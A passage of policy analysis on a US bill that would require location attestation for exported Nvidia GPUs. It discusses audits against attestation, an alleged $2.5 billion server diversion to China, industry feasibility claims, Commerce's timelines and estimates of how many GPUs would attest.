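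Commerce would have good reason to ask for more than audits. Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Supermicro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the real hardware moved on after inspections. An inspector who only counted boxes could miss this, but attestation would expose the empty shells because they can't sign a challenge. Rehman adds that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so operators would have time to prepare.

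The March text of the bill limits the initial requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so Commerce's demands may also depend on what chipmakers can do by then. That gives the industry an incentive to call tracking impractical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

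Nvidia seems to have taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement the measures but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is stronger evidence, because a company is unlikely to make its customers use a tool it believes cannot work. Attestation in ordinary operation is therefore plausibly feasible for Blackwell and Rubin by the March text's standard. The case is harder to make for Hopper, so Commerce might have to accept monitoring or inspections for any Hoppers that exporters still ship.

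Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Under the March text, Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the bill passes in December 2026, Commerce might not require them until late 2030, and it could decide not to require them at all.

How many attesting GPUs the bill could add therefore depends mainly on which mechanisms Commerce accepts. Nvidia's projected sales for 2026 correspond to about 8 million GPUs. If annual sales stayed near that level, a quarter of the GPUs went abroad, and Commerce accepted only mechanisms based on attestation, about 2 million more GPUs would attest each year, some 20 times the number now enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. If Commerce accepted audits and company certifications instead, the bill could add none.

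Neither the bill nor Nvidia's conditions would apply to GPUs that a US company buys and keeps in the United States. For example, xAI could keep running all 230,000 GPUs that Colossus had in June 2025 without any of them attesting.
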